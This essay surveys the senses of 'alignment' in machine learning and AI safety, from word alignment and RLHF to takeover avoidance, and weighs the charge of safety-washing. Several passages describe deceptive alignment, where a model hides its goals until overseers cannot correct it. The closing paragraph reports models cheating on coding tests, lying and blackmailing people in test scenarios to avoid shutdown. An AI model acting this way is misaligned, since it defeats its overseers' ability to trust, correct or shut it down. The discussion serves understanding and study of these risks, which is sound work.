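# The many meanings of "alignment" and their effect on counts of AI safety research, funding and safety claims

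## What "alignment" means in machine learning and AI safety

In artificial intelligence, alignment means bringing one thing into agreement with another. In AI safety, the term usually refers to making AI systems pursue goals, or behave in ways, that people would endorse. Machine learning researchers also use it for narrower technical tasks, such as pairing the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, matching pictures to captions, or training a chatbot to follow requests. These uses developed in partly separate research communities, and it is not always clear from a paper's title which meaning is intended.

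Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, note that alignment is a relation between an x and a y, so a definition has to specify what is aligned with what. Both vary widely. The x may be a French word, a chatbot's replies, or the objectives of a future machine more capable than any person.

### Matching words, vectors and pictures

Machine translation researchers used the word "alignment" long before AI safety researchers did. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM worked with the French and English proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. They treated an alignment as a set of connections showing which English word each French word came from. For example, when "And the program has been implemented" is translated as "Le programme a été mis en application", "the" connects to "Le", "program" to "programme", and "implemented"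 to the three words "mis en application", while "And" connects to nothing. Six English words and seven French words allow 42 possible connections. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2<sup>42</sup> possible alignments, about 4.4 trillion. The IBM models give each alignment a probability, and an algorithm searches for the most probable one.

Researchers still publish on this task. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) passes a sentence and its translation separately through part of a translation model, which produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. It then computes the similarity of every cross-language pair and keeps the pairs that pass a threshold in both directions. The usual score is the alignment error rate, where lower is better. Without extra training, the method scored 6.8 for English and French and 43.2 for English and Japanese.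 In such papers, "better alignment" means fewer mistakes in pairing words.

Researchers can also align whole vocabularies, rather than the words within one sentence. Training on large amounts of text gives each word a vector, or embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for the numbers one to five, and those for several animals, formed much the same patterns in English and Spanish. This suggested that a single linear map might convert one language's vectors into the other's. They fitted such a map to 5,000 word pairs and tested it on the next 1,000 words.

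Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used a version that later became common, in which the map must be an orthogonal matrix. If $x_i$ is the vector of a source word and $y_i$ the vector of its translation, the task is to find

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

The matrix $W$ moves every source vector, and the sum measures how far the moved vectors are from the vectors of the translated words. The condition $W^\top W = I$ limits $W$ to rotations and reflections.

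As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose an English model places "one" at (2, 1) and "four" at (1, 3), while a Spanish model places "uno" at (−1, 2) and "cuatro" at (−3, 1). Before any mapping, the squared distances between the two pairs are 10 and 20, which sum to 30. Rotating the English points a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), reduces the sum to zero. The same rotation can also translate words that weren't used to fit it. If "two" lies at (2, 2), it moves to (−2, 2), where with luck the nearest Spanish word is "dos".

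The map is restricted to rotations mainly because a rotation preserves the distances and angles among the English words, so it cannot damage what the English vectors already captured. The problem also has an exact solution. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the paired vectors and $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $YX^\top$, then $W^* = UV^\top$. Conneau and colleagues then found a good rotation without any dictionary, and reached 66.2% accuracy on an English–Italian word translation benchmark, compared with 63.7% for the best method that had used one. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the same orthogonal alignment to vectors from large language models.

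Pictures and text can share a space too. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained a system named ALIGN on about 1.8 billion web images and the short descriptions attached to them. One network turns an image into a vector $x$ and another turns a description into a vector $y$. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of image $i$ and description $j$ is the dot product of their two vectors. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training lowers the quantity

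$$L = -\frac{\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}/\tau}}$$

together with a twin that runs from text to image. Here $p_i$ is the probability that the system gives to the right description of image $i$ out of all those in the batch, and $\tau$ is a learned number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Lowering $L$ pulls matched pairs together and pushes the rest apart. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) uses "misaligned" for the pairs that do not match, so a photograph of a dog with a caption about a bridge is misaligned in this vocabulary. Nobody's conduct is at issue.

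Researchers also measure this kind of agreement in existing models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) reports that for concepts such as "Jupiter", the text and image representations inside a vision-language model already agree in its first layer. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compare separately trained vision and language models. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they find the image's ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model and the caption's ten nearest according to the language model, then count the overlap. On Wikipedia captions, the overlap between one vision model and one language model peaked at 0.143, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, while two vision models reached 0.538.

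Herbst and colleagues also ask whether alignment rises with capability. On a dataset with detailed captions, language models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, agreed more closely with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66). Scores on a test of school mathematics showed no significant link with agreement. These findings concern only the geometry of the models' vectors, though a reader from AI safety could easily take "capability-alignment trend" for reassuring news about powerful models.

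### Instruction tuning and RLHF

A large language model is first trained to predict text, so it may continue a request instead of following it. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, may reply with more story assignments. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow requests. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) coined the term for training on existing datasets rewritten as instructions. After training on more than 60 such datasets, the paper's model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests without seeing worked examples first. The paper presented this result as an improvement in performance on unfamiliar tasks.

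OpenAI presented a closely related kind of training as alignment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT by adding reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings steer the training. About 40 contractors first wrote good replies to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, using some 13,000 prompts.

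Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine replies from the models. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The training widens the gap between the scores of a preferred reply and one ranked below it.

In the last step the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left to itself this process can overshoot, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of human judgment, and strange text may happen to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

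$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model from the first step. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, describes the formula as the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a reply earns a reward of 2.0 and is four times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the logarithm is about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is then 0.69 and the net reward is 1.31. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$.

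Ouyang and colleagues then found that the new models had become worse at some older tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in.

Their paper is a large part of why "alignment" is now associated with post-training. It opens by noting that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concludes that "these models are not aligned with their users". It later concedes that the definition of alignment has long been vague, and adopts two definitions, that a model should act in accordance with the user's intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless.

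The main measure was how often contractors preferred one model's replies to another's, which is narrower than either definition. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks where an answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but not when the prompt left that out. It showed no improvement on tests of bias.

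Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured "human values" at large. The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the models as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product, but warned that they were far from fully aligned or fully safe. It said the training could also be seen as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could reach only through careful prompting.

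RLHF has since become one part of a larger set of training methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the field grew from its core methods into today's range of post-training, meaning all training after a model's first pass over large amounts of text. The book places RLHF between instruction tuning and a newer method that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The newer method is meant to raise performance, and whether it also counts as alignment depends on who is using the term.

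### Values, intentions and takeover

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used "value alignment" to mean bringing an AI system's utility function, the quantity it works to maximise, into line with humanity's values. Value alignment therefore requires more than obedient replies. Other researchers apply the term to a system's conduct as well as its objectives. If they trained a model until its moral judgments matched those collected from people in several countries, they would report progress in value alignment.

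A paper on aligning AI with human values would first have to specify whose values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that people agree about human values only while the idea stays abstract. Anyone who writes instructions for annotators must decide which values matter, how to measure them, and whose interpretation of them counts.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, uses "alignment" more narrowly, to mean building AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want. Others call this intent alignment. The definition depends on what the system is trying to do, so an assistant that books the wrong flight because it misreads a calendar is incompetent rather than misaligned. An assistant that reads the calendar correctly but books a more expensive flight because its training rewarded commissions is misaligned. A paper on coding models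 would be using this sense if it separated the bugs a model could not fix from those it could have fixed but left in place.

Intent alignment and value alignment require different behavior whenever an operator wants something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm in the real world. The blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* contrasts a translation app, which only needs to translate when asked, with an agent that has wide powers and acts on its own initiative. If the agent's values turn out to differ from its owner's, the owner may be unable to take those powers back.

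Jha and colleagues sort the field into three concepts. One of them, takeover avoidance, means ensuring that a very capable AI does not pursue goals that lead it to seize control from people. Developers find it hard to write down, or to train into a machine, everything that people care about, so a powerful system may end up with a somewhat different objective. Because more power helps with almost any objective, a system that expected people to correct it would have a reason to hide its aim until they no longer could. A paper that tests whether a model conceals its goals from its overseers would fall under takeover avoidance. Researchers often call this behaviour "deceptive alignment", although the model only appears to be aligned.

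### A short history of the phrase

Jha and colleagues trace the safety meaning to work on highly advanced future systems, beginning with Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2014 and with Russell in 2015. The phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016, in writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concerned with AI takeover. The early definitions were broader than the concern that motivated them. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, and Russell wrote of human values in general. Christiano, who had written about "AI control", switched to "AI alignment" in 2017, and academic and industry researchers had adopted the phrase by 2018.

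According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, GPT-3 made it clear that getting a model to do what people ask was a separate problem from making it more capable, and AI researchers began to use "alignment" for the practical task of making language models do what they wanted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About a year later, Kirk and colleagues wrote that alignment had drawn "unprecedented attention in the past year" from researchers, developers, policymakers and citizens. They did not count papers to support this, but they did collect competing definitions of alignment. These involved aligning AI with people's standards, wants, motives, expectations, goals, communication norms, and revealed, stated or idealised preferences.

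### One sentence in seven senses

An abstract in any of these literatures might contain the sentence "our method improves alignment". The table shows what the sentence would mean in each and the sort of evidence that would normally support it.

| Sense | What "our method improves alignment" reports | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Word alignment | The program pairs words with their translations more accurately | A lower alignment error rate |
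| Embedding alignment across languages | A word's vector lands closer to that of its translation | More correct entries in a bilingual dictionary |
| Image–text matching | Pictures and their own captions have more similar vectors | Better results when searching for images by text |
| Instruction tuning and RLHF | The model follows requests better, or people prefer its replies | Ratings and head-to-head comparisons |
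| Value alignment | The system's objectives or conduct agree better with human values | Agreement with the judgments of some chosen group |
| Intent alignment | The system more reliably tries to do what its operator wants | Fewer cases where it could have done as asked and did something else |
| Takeover avoidance | A very capable AI is less likely to pursue goals that lead it to seize control | Indirect tests on today's models, such as tests for hidden goals |

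One experiment can support a claim of alignment in one sense of the word and undermine it in another. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly prompted to do so. That is an improvement in instruction following, but few people would call it an improvement in value alignment.

### Precision and recall

Anyone who searches for or counts work on alignment encounters all these meanings together. Two standard measures of a search's quality are precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant items that the search retrieves.

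In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 papers, 100 are about takeover avoidance. A search for "alignment" returns 300 papers, 60 of them about takeover avoidance. Its precision is 20% (60 of 300), and its recall is 60% (60 of 100) because the other 40 relevant papers don't contain the word. A stricter search for "AI alignment" returns 50 papers, 40 of them relevant, which raises precision to 80% and lowers recall to 40%.

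Improving one measure often worsens the other. Mikolov and colleagues found the same trade-off when they let their translation program skip any word whose mapped vector had no close Spanish neighbour. With no threshold for closeness, the program attempted 92.5% of the test words, and its first guess was right for 53% of those. At the strictest threshold, its first guess was right for 78% of the words it attempted, but it attempted only 17% of the test words, so the share of all test words it translated correctly fell from about 49% to about 13%.

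Both measures also depend on what the searcher counts as relevant. Suppose 300 other papers in the archive are about RLHF, the first search returned 150 of them, and the searcher decides to count all 300 as relevant. There are now 400 relevant papers, and 210 of them are among the 300 results. Precision rises from 20% to 70% and recall falls from 60% to 52.5%, although the archive, the search term and the results are the same.

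## The case that the broad word makes AI look safer than it is

A developer who announces a "more aligned" model may mean only that users prefer its replies. Several researchers argue that this ambiguity is harmful because people who associate alignment with preventing disaster will conclude that disaster has become less likely. In the 2026 essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, machine learning researcher David Krueger, a founding research director of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, lists five confusions that the word can cause and concludes that all of them make "the situation seem better than it is".

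### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The complaint first circulated as "safetywashing", a term that Scholl (2022) adapted from the environmentalists' "greenwashing" in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl illustrated greenwashing with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. As alignment attracted money and talent, Scholl expected more people to "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are". One start-up, for example, planned to train AI models to use every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the company reasoned partly that the work would gather feedback about people's preferences.

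Scholl popularised the term but probably did not invent it. One commenter recalled hearing "safety-washing" often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

*Beware safety washing* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines safety washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. A company might do this by choosing whichever approach to safety suits it, or by setting up and publicising a safety team that has little power. The post describes four harms: people lose track of what matters, they unknowingly work for or fund harmful projects, they feel falsely secure, and companies have less reason to reduce the harm they cause because the label already wins them approval.

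The term "safetywashing" later came to cover research results as well as company publicity. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied it to capability gains "misrepresented as safety advancements". By 2026, critics such as Krueger were making the same complaint about the word "alignment" itself.

### The argument step by step

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Post-training turns a text predictor into a product that people will pay for.
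2. Developers call this work alignment.
3. Many people take alignment to mean safety.
4. Commercial work therefore earns credit as safety work, and attracts researchers and money on that basis.
5. As the products improve, the danger that first motivated the field looks partly solved.

Few people dispute that post-training makes products useful. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on an early chatbot: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Paul Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues instead of using RLHF. Ngo doubts this. The argument holds either way, because training on good dialogues is also post-training, and developers call that alignment too.

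Examples of RLHF being labelled as alignment are also easy to find. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes alignment as a cornerstone of post-training, "primarily in the form of" RLHF. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it said that it used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", which are three different claims.

On one AI safety forum, a participant complained that calling present-day models "aligned" had started with OpenAI and ChatGPT, that senior alignment researchers had mostly avoided it, and that it would predictably cause confusion. Others pointed out that Anthropic had used the word this way seven months before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had done so in 2021, in its paper on the code-writing model Codex. ChatGPT may still have made the usage popular.

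It is less clear how many people equate alignment with safety. Jessica Dai's essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) notes that 80,000 Hours, an influential careers organisation, used the two words interchangeably in its advice. Krueger likewise finds that people who work on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction and comparable disasters, often conflate them. But Krueger's companion essay, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, quotes a researcher who claimed no credit for safety: "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Outsiders, who meet the word in announcements, may be more likely to equate the two than people who work on post-training.

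Ngo gives an example of the label attracting researchers. In 2021 John Schulman's team at OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman giving reasons to think of it as an alignment project, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This persuaded several researchers who wanted to work on alignment to join. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release Ngo considers one of the events that have most accelerated AI.

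The pseudonymous writer plex (2026) points out in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* that product work suits the skills AI companies already have, gives quick experimental results, makes money at once and is easier for funders to judge. These advantages would draw people and money towards product work whatever it was called. Only the further support it gains, if any, because people mistake it for protection against takeover is due to the word "alignment".

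The evidence is thin for the last step, which concerns what people believe. According to plex, confusing the two kinds of progress seems to be giving many people in AI safety "a false sense of security", but the post offers no survey or other measurement of this. At least one prominent researcher uses the broad word without being falsely reassured. In Qureshi's 2026 summary of an interview, Owain Evans counts today's helpful chatbots as a success for alignment techniques but considers those techniques nowhere near reliable enough for AI that makes much higher-stakes decisions. In Evans's own research, Claude, Anthropic's model, gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

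Most of the critics above fear an AI takeover, whereas Dai thinks that talk of existential risk mainly inflates the technology's reputation. Yet Dai makes a similar charge, that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise", and remarks that focus groups were the original reinforcement learning with human feedback. A reader can therefore accept the first four steps without believing that takeover is likely.

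### Doing what we want and wanting to do it

Krueger's central distinction is between getting a language model to do what we want and getting it to *want* to do what we want. A model may want to do what we want but lack the skill. It may also do everything its users ask without wanting to, for some other reason, and stop when that reason no longer applies.

The second case is the worrying one, because good behaviour is evidence for both sincerity and pretence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer sees a 50% chance that a new model sincerely wants to do what people ask, a 20% chance that it is only pretending to while people can still correct it, and a 30% chance that it will openly ignore them. Sincere and pretending models both pass a behavioural test 95% of the time, and openly disobedient ones pass 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is sincere rises from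 50% to 68%, the chance that it is pretending rises from 20% to 27%, and the chance that it is openly disobedient falls from 30% to 4%. Sincerity is still two and a half times as likely as pretence, as it was before the test.

Krueger calls the missing piece "the assurance problem", which is how to tell whether alignment has succeeded. Krueger writes that when a company calls a model aligned, it means the model seems aligned to the company, but people who hear the claim may assume it rests on something stronger. Krueger also argues that no model is perfectly aligned, so what matters is how aligned is enough, which nobody knows. Krueger adds that methods that work now may fail on much more capable systems, particularly if AI itself designs them, and that an AI that faithfully serves a company or a group planning a coup could still cause a catastrophe.

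A commenter on plex's post asked for evidence that present methods would fail to transfer to more capable models, and suggested that each new model might hold its principles more deeply than the last. plex conceded that the post had not explained why each method would fail, and another commenter answered that companies should have to show that their methods will work. The dispute is unresolved, but the case against the broad word doesn't require the pessimists to be right. If nobody knows whether today's methods will transfer, people who use the word to count success with chatbots as progress on superintelligence are already claiming too much.

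### Why the word stays vague

Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, offers a reason why researchers might not have cleared up this confusion. A "conflationary alliance" is a group that agrees that a word is important because its members mean different things by it. The more meanings the word covers, the more people can join. Defining it precisely would split them into factions, so alliances that resist definition tend to last longer.

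Critch developed the idea from about thirty informal conversations, over roughly ten years, about what people meant by "consciousness". They gave some seventeen different answers, from introspection to the sense of balance, and more than 80% seemed surprised by the others' answers. Critch took few notes and reconstructed the results from memory, and one reviewer on LessWrong called the post the kind of study the site should not publish. Critch names "alignment" and "safety" as other possible cases but declines to argue for them in that post. In the introduction to a later series, *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch says only that the same "may be true" of them. The analogy to alignment is plausible, but nobody in these discussions has tested it.

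Kirk and colleagues compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called "empty signifiers", vague terms that unite people with different aims around a goal none of them has defined. They call alignment a "rhetorical placeholder" for an aspiration that few would object to. On Critch's theory, this vagueness can persist after practical work begins. Annotators need definite instructions, as Kirk and colleagues point out, but a team may define its terms exactly in the annotation guidelines and still announce the result as "alignment".

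Such an alliance has obvious benefits for AI companies, but it has also helped the people worried about extinction. Krueger says they adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger thinks this partly worked. In August 2022, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast mocked the resulting closeness between the two groups by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties.

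### Deliberate misuse and honest drift

Some accounts of safety-washing imply deceit, but a footnote in *Beware safety washing* borrows a scheme from an article on AI ethics that sorts "washers" into those who act from ignorance, those who stretch good motives too far, those who spin the truth, and those who lie. Scholl's post already allowed for innocent cases, since sincere people had surely put up some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels.

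Much of the change in the meaning of "alignment" seems to have happened gradually, without any intent to mislead. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger preferred "AI alignment" to "AI safety" because it was then the more specific term for work on existential risk. The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* also preferred "alignment", while noting that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill". Ngo is more critical, and accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of lying about the motives for racing ahead, but attributes most of the history to motivated reasoning by people who wanted to matter and were reluctant to criticise the powerful. Anthropic's first paper proposed a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", and Ngo admits to not knowing which of its authors sincerely thought they were advancing alignment more than capabilities.

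The argument holds even if the word's meaning drifted without anyone intending to mislead, because readers who mistake evidence about helpfulness for evidence about takeover will still be too confident. Intent does matter for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. People whose usage drifted by accident may welcome a clearer term, but people who benefit from the confusion can be expected to stretch the new term too.

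Calling something safety-washing also requires some agreement about what safety is. One commenter on *Beware safety washing* observed that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety in the way that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause extinction weak, and works on biased or unreliable systems instead, is making AI safer by their own standard. The commenter feared that "safety-washing" would become a "bludgeon" against such people, and the post's author agreed this was a good point. The accusation is fair only when someone presents a result as relevant to a risk that it does not address.

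### What would have to be observed

This view is right only if the word changes what people believe. To test that, researchers could show funders or policymakers the same InstructGPT results, headed "alignment" for half of them and "instruction following" for the rest, and then ask them all how likely an AI takeover is. If the view is right, those who saw "alignment" should give lower estimates. If the two groups' estimates matched, any reassurance would come from the models' good behaviour and not from the label.

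For the argument to hold, the errors would also have to be mainly reassuring, and in at least one clear case they might not be. A few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2022), in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, warned that people annoyed by timid chatbots might come to see alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against the whole field. They would then think less of alignment research without feeling any safer. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term applications*, shared that worry but not the view that existential safety work and near-term applications are separate.

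Finally, the mistaken beliefs would have to affect decisions. Funders or regulators would need to have relied on totals of papers or grants that were presented as work on preventing AI takeover but consisted largely of ordinary post-training. It would also have to be true that some recruits to projects like WebGPT would have worked on something else if the project had had a plainer name. If they would have joined anyway for the salary or prestige, the incentives are the cause, and a more precise vocabulary would not have changed much.

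## The case for using the word broadly

People who defend the broad use of "alignment" deny that the word once had a narrow meaning that AI companies then stretched. The charge of safety-washing is easiest to make if that history is true. Defenders also argue that some instruction training counts as alignment under a strict definition, that RLHF began partly as safety research, and that a narrow definition excludes useful academic work.

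### Whether a narrow meaning came first

*OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a forum post written after ChatGPT's release, objected to treating toxic or biased answers as misalignment. It said, "The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone", and suggested that OpenAI's broader use of the word might be "alignment-washing".

Paul Christiano, evidently the writer of one reply, answered that alignment had never meant this. The writer recalls renaming a blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", a change that another forum post, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, attributes to Christiano. Christiano pointed to the breadth of the early definitions from Russell and MIRI. Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI had proposed "alignment" to Christiano as a synonym for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to act on behalf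 of the person who built it. The early definitions and the control problem are all broader than preventing extinction.

Christiano was harsher about Yudkowsky's definition, which covered all research relevant to building advanced AI that produces good outcomes when people run it. Practically anything might count under it, so people argue about the word when they really disagree about which problems matter. On this account, the term is unclear because the community that coined it had been "bad at defining and using terms", not because outsiders corrupted it.

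The critic conceded that alignment had probably never referred exclusively to existential risk, but maintained that discussion of it on LessWrong had usually been about that risk. Christiano's call for research proposals, *AI alignment topics*, gives this some support. It defined alignment broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", but restricted funding to work that addressed existential risk and would advance alignment more than AI in general. These conditions made the purpose clear to applicants. Company announcements that use the word usually don't include such conditions.

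The history shows that companies did not take over a narrow term, though outsiders may still misread the broad one. But it does not show that the early definitions covered everything now marketed as alignment. A chatbot that follows requests, for example, falls far short of Russell's definition.

Limiting "alignment" to superintelligence would still leave a dispute over which current research counts. Christiano observed that if the control problem concerns only superintelligent systems, then either nobody is doing control research today, or researchers must claim that their experiments on present models are relevant to future ones. Whether they are is a disputed empirical question that a definition can't settle.

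### Understanding a request and acting on it

The critic then made a narrower claim, that getting GPT to "better understand and follow instructions" is capability work. Christiano agreed that teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its capability. But if the model already understands them and the training gets it to follow them, Christiano would call that alignment. This fits Christiano's definition of intent alignment.

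Suppose a hospital clerk asks a model in Welsh to sort some appointments by ward, and it sorts them by date. When the clerk asks it to explain the request, it gets the meaning wrong, though it handles the same request correctly in English. More training in Welsh fixes this. The model was already following the request as it understood it, so the training improved only its understanding.

Now suppose the clerk asks in English for a summary of at most 100 words and the model writes 300, because earlier training rewarded long answers. The model can state the limit and recognize that its summary exceeds it, and it writes a good 90-word summary when the prompt is worded differently. Training it to respect the limit changes how it responds to such requests but adds little to what it can do.

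OpenAI's remark that InstructGPT's training unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had suggests that part of the gain was of this second kind. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021 and later moved to Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is "just as smart and agentic". If two models can be equally capable and behave so differently, post-training must affect something besides capability.

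Many results do not show whether a failure was one of capability or alignment. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text. GPT-3 may have been unable to infer that it should keep to the text, or unable to identify what the text supported. Either would be a failure of capability. It may instead have been able to do both and still not kept to the text, which would be a failure of alignment. The published percentages fit any mixture of the three.

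Better measurement could only partly separate gains in understanding from gains in follow-through. Before training, a model might understand 60 requests out of 100 and carry out 40 of those. After training, it might understand 85 and carry out 80, a gain of 40 successes. If only its understanding had improved, and it still carried out two-thirds of what it understood, it would have gained about 17. If only its follow-through had improved, it would have gained about 16. The remaining 7 successes required both improvements, so crediting them to either one would be arbitrary. Understanding is also hard to measure separately because the usual way to test whether a model understands a request is to ask it, which is another request it may not carry out.

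Unlike Christiano, some people would count even the Welsh training as alignment, because they think an aligned system aims at what its operator actually wants, not merely at what it believes the operator wants. Correcting a misunderstanding would then make the system more aligned. On either view, the argument justifies only part of what companies call alignment. A developer who reports that users prefer a new model's replies has not shown that the earlier model understood their requests and neglected them, which the strict sense requires.

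### RLHF as safety research

Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF. When TIME asked how the technique came about, he began by saying he had long thought about what a plausible solution to alignment would look like. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) gives the reasoning in more detail. It describes the simplest plausible approach as having people judge a model's actions by their expected consequences, then training the model towards actions they rate highly. Christiano expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until it could turn on its overseers too quickly for them to react.

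Before 2017, though, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had no interest in these deeper difficulties. Getting RLHF to work was meant to make research on them possible. Several proposed remedies use the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer.

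Critics reply that the work sped up the technology it was supposed to make safe. One commenter on the post attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, bringing human-level AI forward by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release and a few days for his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Both sides are guessing, and their estimates rest on different views of how easily OpenAI could have built ChatGPT some other way.

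Critics also say that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers would otherwise have patched the same symptoms with cruder tricks. This reasonably defends inventing the method but gives little support to the broad label. Christiano says that improving RLHF is not automatically "alignment", and asks researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses. Suitable targets include failures too rare to show up in training, tasks where people cannot easily judge the answer, and cases where a model knows something that it does not reveal. A company that uses RLHF to make a shopping assistant more pleasant is using the technique without the argument that made it safety research. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum summary of a 2023 critique,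 also cites Christiano's description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make harder alignment problems easier to work on.

More recent work bears on whether the methods carry over to stronger models. In early 2025, Leike was getting nervous because models trained with much more reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying. Most would also blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added training data aimed at behaviour like blackmail, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

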